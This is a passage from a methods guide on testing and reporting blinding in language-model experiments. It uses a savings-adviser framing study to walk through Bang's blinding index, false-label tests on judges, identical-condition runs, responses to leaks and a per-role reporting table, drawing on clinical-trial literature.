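Bang, Ni and Davis (2004), in *Assessment of blinding in clinical trials*, proposed what is now a common way to summarise such guesses. Muñoz Laguna, Kolahi and Bang (2025), in *Unmasking three blinding indices for randomized controlled trials*, give the formula, which applies to each group separately:

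Bang's blinding index = (right − wrong) / (right + wrong + don't know)

The index is 1 if every guess is right, 0 if right and wrong guesses are equal in number, and −1 if every guess is wrong. Suppose one judge guesses the frame of all 600 redacted conversations.

| Frame | Right | Wrong | Don't know | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain | 150 | 90 | 60 | (150 − 90) / 300 = 0.20 |
| Loss | 135 | 105 | 60 | (135 − 105) / 300 = 0.10 |

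Leaving out the "don't know" answers would inflate the figures to 0.25 and 0.125. If the guesses are independent, the 95% confidence intervals are about 0.10 to 0.30 in the gain frame and about 0.00 to 0.20 in the loss frame. So the judge can probably guess the frame slightly better than chance. Some researchers treat an index below 0.2 or 0.3 as successful blinding, but Muñoz Laguna and colleagues call these cut-offs ad hoc and recommend looking at the estimates and their intervals.

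The researchers need the index for both frames, because one alone can be misleading. In an acupuncture trial that Muñoz Laguna and colleagues reanalysed, all 42 patients who had real acupuncture guessed that it was real, which gives an index of 1. But 19 of the 21 patients who had the sham treatment also guessed that it was real, which gives an index of −0.81. Hardly anyone could tell the treatments apart, despite the index of 1 for real acupuncture. A judge that answers "loss" every time would produce the same pattern.

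They also calculated the index for a trial in which cardiologists reviewed initial readings of heart scans and guessed whether each came from an AI system or a sonographer. The indices were 0.07 and 0.09, and about 43% of the answers were "don't know". The cardiologists plainly had very little idea, but the confidence intervals excluded zero because there were nearly 3,500 guesses, and a sample that large can reveal a leak too small to matter.

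A language model may answer "don't know" out of caution, or almost never give that answer, and either habit changes the index. The researchers can follow up by asking an undecided judge to pick a frame anyway. When a 1994 trial of a cholesterol drug did this, 79 undecided participants in the drug group guessed the drug and 86 guessed the placebo, so most of them really didn't know.

### Why a right guess doesn't prove a leak

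If the frame changes how the adviser behaves, a judge can guess the frame from the behaviour. Suppose the adviser is pushy in 60% of the loss conversations and 40% of the gain conversations. A judge that has seen no label but assumes that pushy advisers had the loss sheet will be right 60% of the time in both frames. The index will then be 0.20 in both, even though the blinding is perfect, and a larger real effect would raise it further and make the blinding look worse.

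Clinical researchers have argued about this problem for more than twenty years. *Measuring the success of blinding in RCTs* describes two reviews in which only 2% and 8% of blinded trials had tested their blinding. The reviewers wanted more trials to do so. Sackett (2004), in the letter *Turning a blind eye*, objected that guesses made at the end of a trial don't separate failed blinding from correct hunches about which drug works. In another letter with the same title, Senn (2004) argued that in a successful double-blind trial, the treatment's effect *should* reveal who received it. Altman, Schulz and Moher (2004), in a third, added that side effects can also influence the guesses.

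The sceptics have largely prevailed in CONSORT, the main reporting guideline for randomised trials. According to the EQUATOR Network's *20b. How blinding was achieved*, neither the 2010 nor the 2025 version requires a test of blinding, though researchers who run one should report it in full, with its limitations. However, *Methodological and reporting recommendations for clinical trials in Nutritional Psychiatry* recommends testing everyone who is supposed to be blind, and mentions a suggestion that earlier tests may be more accurate.

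Lensen, Afroz and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating blinding in trials of endometrial scratching*, tested whether it matters when participants are asked to guess their treatment. The 278 women in their analysis were trying to conceive and had either a procedure that scratches the lining of the womb or a sham version. The researchers randomly assigned them to guess which one they'd had either soon after the procedure or three months later, when they knew whether they were pregnant.

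In the scratching group, the index was 0.60 for early guesses and 0.41 for late ones. In the sham group, it was 0.19 and 0.27. The early figures suggest that the sham failed to blind many women, and pain is a likely reason. The average pain score was 4.5 out of 10 for the real procedure and 1.4 for the sham.

The late guesses also varied with the outcome. All nine women who became pregnant after the real procedure guessed that they'd had it, compared with 29 of the 57 who didn't become pregnant. In the sham group, five of the eight pregnant women guessed the real procedure, compared with 15 of the other 62. The numbers are small, but the two trials found no evidence that scratching affects pregnancy. So a successful outcome can sway people's guesses even when it isn't evidence of which treatment they had.

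The savings experiment can also include an early guess, in which a separate session of the judge reads only the redacted opening of the conversation, before the adviser has recommended anything, and guesses the frame. If the index is already high, the redaction or a stray label is a more likely explanation than pressure. The researchers can also compare conversations that received the same pressure score. If the judge still guesses well among those, it is using something other than the pressure it recorded, although that could be another legitimate difference in the adviser's behaviour.

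### False labels on the same transcripts

The fourth check measures how a frame label affects the judges' scores. The researchers take 100 finished transcripts, 50 from each frame, and have every judge score each one twice in separate sessions. Each transcript carries the label "loss" in one session and "gain" in the other, in random order, so half the labels are false. With three judges, this takes 600 scores.

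If identical transcripts receive an average rating of 3.4 when labelled "loss" and 3.1 when labelled "gain", the label alone moves the scores by 0.3. If the researchers have reported a frame effect of 0.5 and then discover that the judges saw the true labels throughout, they can't safely correct the effect to 0.2 by subtracting 0.3.

The subtraction assumes that the label adds the same amount to both kinds of transcript. The table shows two sets of invented results. In each set, the averages are 3.4 and 3.1, and the difference is 0.5 when every label is true.

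| | Labelled "loss" | Labelled "gain" | Effect of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Case 1:** loss transcripts | 3.5 | 3.2 | 0.3 |
| **Case 1:** gain transcripts | 3.3 | 3.0 | 0.3 |
| **Case 2:** loss transcripts | 3.6 | 3.1 | 0.5 |
| **Case 2:** gain transcripts | 3.2 | 3.1 | 0.1 |

In Case 1, the loss transcripts score 0.2 higher than the gain transcripts under either label, so 0.2 is a reasonable estimate. In Case 2, the loss transcripts score 0.4 higher under "loss" and no higher under "gain". The subtraction still gives 0.2, but that is the average of two very different results, and nobody knows which is closer to what the judges would say without a label. The test also needs to use the same judges as the main experiment and show the label in the same place.

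The 0.2 left after subtracting 0.3 from 0.5 is also imprecise. If the two estimates come from separate data and each has a standard error of 0.1, the difference has a standard error of about 0.14, so the true difference could easily be zero. Rescoring the transcripts without labels is better than subtracting.

If the judges in the main experiment never saw a label, there is no label effect to subtract. The 0.3 is then an estimate of the bias an undetected leak could introduce. It may be too low, because a judge that reads "gain" above a transcript full of losses could notice the contradiction and ignore the label. Redacting the transcripts makes this less likely.

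### Two identical conditions

The fifth check is to run the whole experiment with the labels "loss" and "gain" still in the records, but send every adviser the gain sheet. Any difference in pressure beyond chance must then come from the labels or the procedure, such as a revealing folder name, a difference in timing or a faulty data join. Unlike analysing scrambled labels, which tests only the analysis, this run also tests the prompts, the conversations and the scoring.

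The run has to be large enough to keep chance differences small. If the pressure scores of single conversations have a standard deviation of 1.2, the difference between two groups of 300 will usually fall within 0.2 points of zero when there is no fault. With groups of 50 it can reach 0.47 by chance, so a clean result would not rule out a fault nearly as large as the reported effect. Even with no fault, about one run in 20 will show a difference that is statistically significant at the 5% level.

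Identical conditions are particularly useful for detecting effects of time. Zhang and colleagues launched their runs with numbered and unnumbered video frames about 22 hours apart. They spread their work over different times of day so that changes in the load on the companies' servers would average out, but a comparison between runs on different days could still include a difference between the days. Repeating the unnumbered run alongside the numbered one would have shown how large that difference was.

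This check can't find a fault that exists only in the loss sheet, such as a typing error, because no adviser receives that sheet.

### What to do after a breach

The right response depends on which role received the information. If only the judges received it, the conversations are still usable and the researchers can rescore them. Zhang and colleagues did this when they removed the expected scores, and they published both sets of results.

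If the adviser or the simulated client saw the label, the conversations themselves are suspect and the researchers have to run them again. If the leak affected only some loss conversations, they should also rerun the matching gain conversations. Otherwise the new loss conversations would have a later date than the gain conversations they are matched with.

If a rerun is impossible, for instance because the developer has retired the model, the researchers can still work out the most the leak could have changed the result. Suppose the adviser saw the label in 40 of the 300 loss conversations, and those 40 have an average pressure score of 4. The scale starts at 1, so the leak can't have raised their average by more than 3 points. This would raise the average across all 300 loss conversations by at most 40 × 3 / 300 = 0.4 points. A reported difference of 0.5 would shrink to 0.1 in the worst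 case, so the leak can't explain all of it.

If the adviser saw the label in all 300, the same calculation rules out almost nothing. The researchers should then withdraw the claim about framing. They may be able to keep a narrower claim, such as one about how often the adviser recommended the best-suited plan, if they have reason to think the label didn't affect that rate.

Researchers who already know the result will be tempted to excuse a leak that supports it, so they should write down in advance how they will check for leaks and respond to any they find. The SPIRIT statement says that a protocol should describe any planned test of blinding. NC3Rs recommends a blinding plan that lists who knows the group assignments at each stage and who can access the key.

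### What to report for each role

EQUATOR Network's *20a. Who was blinded* mentions a survey of 200 trials described as "double-blind", which had blinded 18 different combinations of people. Under CONSORT 2025, trial reports should state who was blinded and how, including how similar the treatments were. According to the accompanying guidance, they should also state any known compromises of the blinding, and whether each group had one fixed code or each participant had their own. In a sample of 300 reports of blinded trials, only 8% discussed the risk of unblinding.

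In *Who knew?*, Lang and Stroup (2020) propose a standard table that lists, for each role, the information withheld, the method and whether the blinding was compromised. An experiment on a language model needs one more column, for what the person or model in that role could still see or infer. Here is an example for the savings experiment, including the leak in 40 conversations.

| Role | Withheld | Method | Could still see or infer | Compromised? |
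|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser | Frame label, candidate IDs, profile, best-suited plan, hypothesis | Allowlist, new session for each conversation | Frame wording, possibly the purpose | Yes, label visible in 40 conversations |
| Simulated client | Frame label, candidate IDs, best-suited plan, hypothesis | Allowlist, separate session | Frame wording, once the adviser quotes it | No |
| Judges | Frame label, adviser's name, hypothesis, other scores | Opaque IDs, new session for each score | Frame wording in the transcript | No |
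| Prompt writer | Scores, until the prompts were final | Scoring began afterwards | Both frames and the hypothesis | No |
| Analyst | Meaning of the frame codes | A colleague kept the key | Hypothesis, profiles and scores | No |

The report should also give the exact version of every model, the dates of the runs, one complete prompt for each role, and the result of every check, including those that found nothing. A "No" in the last column is weak evidence unless readers know how thoroughly the researchers checked.

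When a result looks odd, the symptom often suggests where to look first.

| Symptom | Likely leak |
|---|---|
| A guesser beats chance with only IDs and run order | Sequential IDs, or frames run in blocks |
| The adviser mentions the client's age before the client does | Profile in a shared message history, a tool's output or a saved file |
| The adviser often picks the best plan before asking anything | Answer in the prompt or plan names, or one plan that suits most clients |
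| The adviser does better in a client's later conversations | Memory or files left over from earlier ones |
| The client rejects two plans and welcomes the third without a reason in its profile | Best-suited plan in the simulator's prompt |
| The client is more nervous in the loss frame before hearing any figures | Frame label in the simulator's prompt |
| The scores cluster around the pilot average | Expected score in the judges' prompt |
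| One judge's scores closely follow another's, even on borderline cases | Earlier scores in the judges' prompt |
| Two identical conditions give different results | Label in a file name or header, a change over time, or a faulty join |
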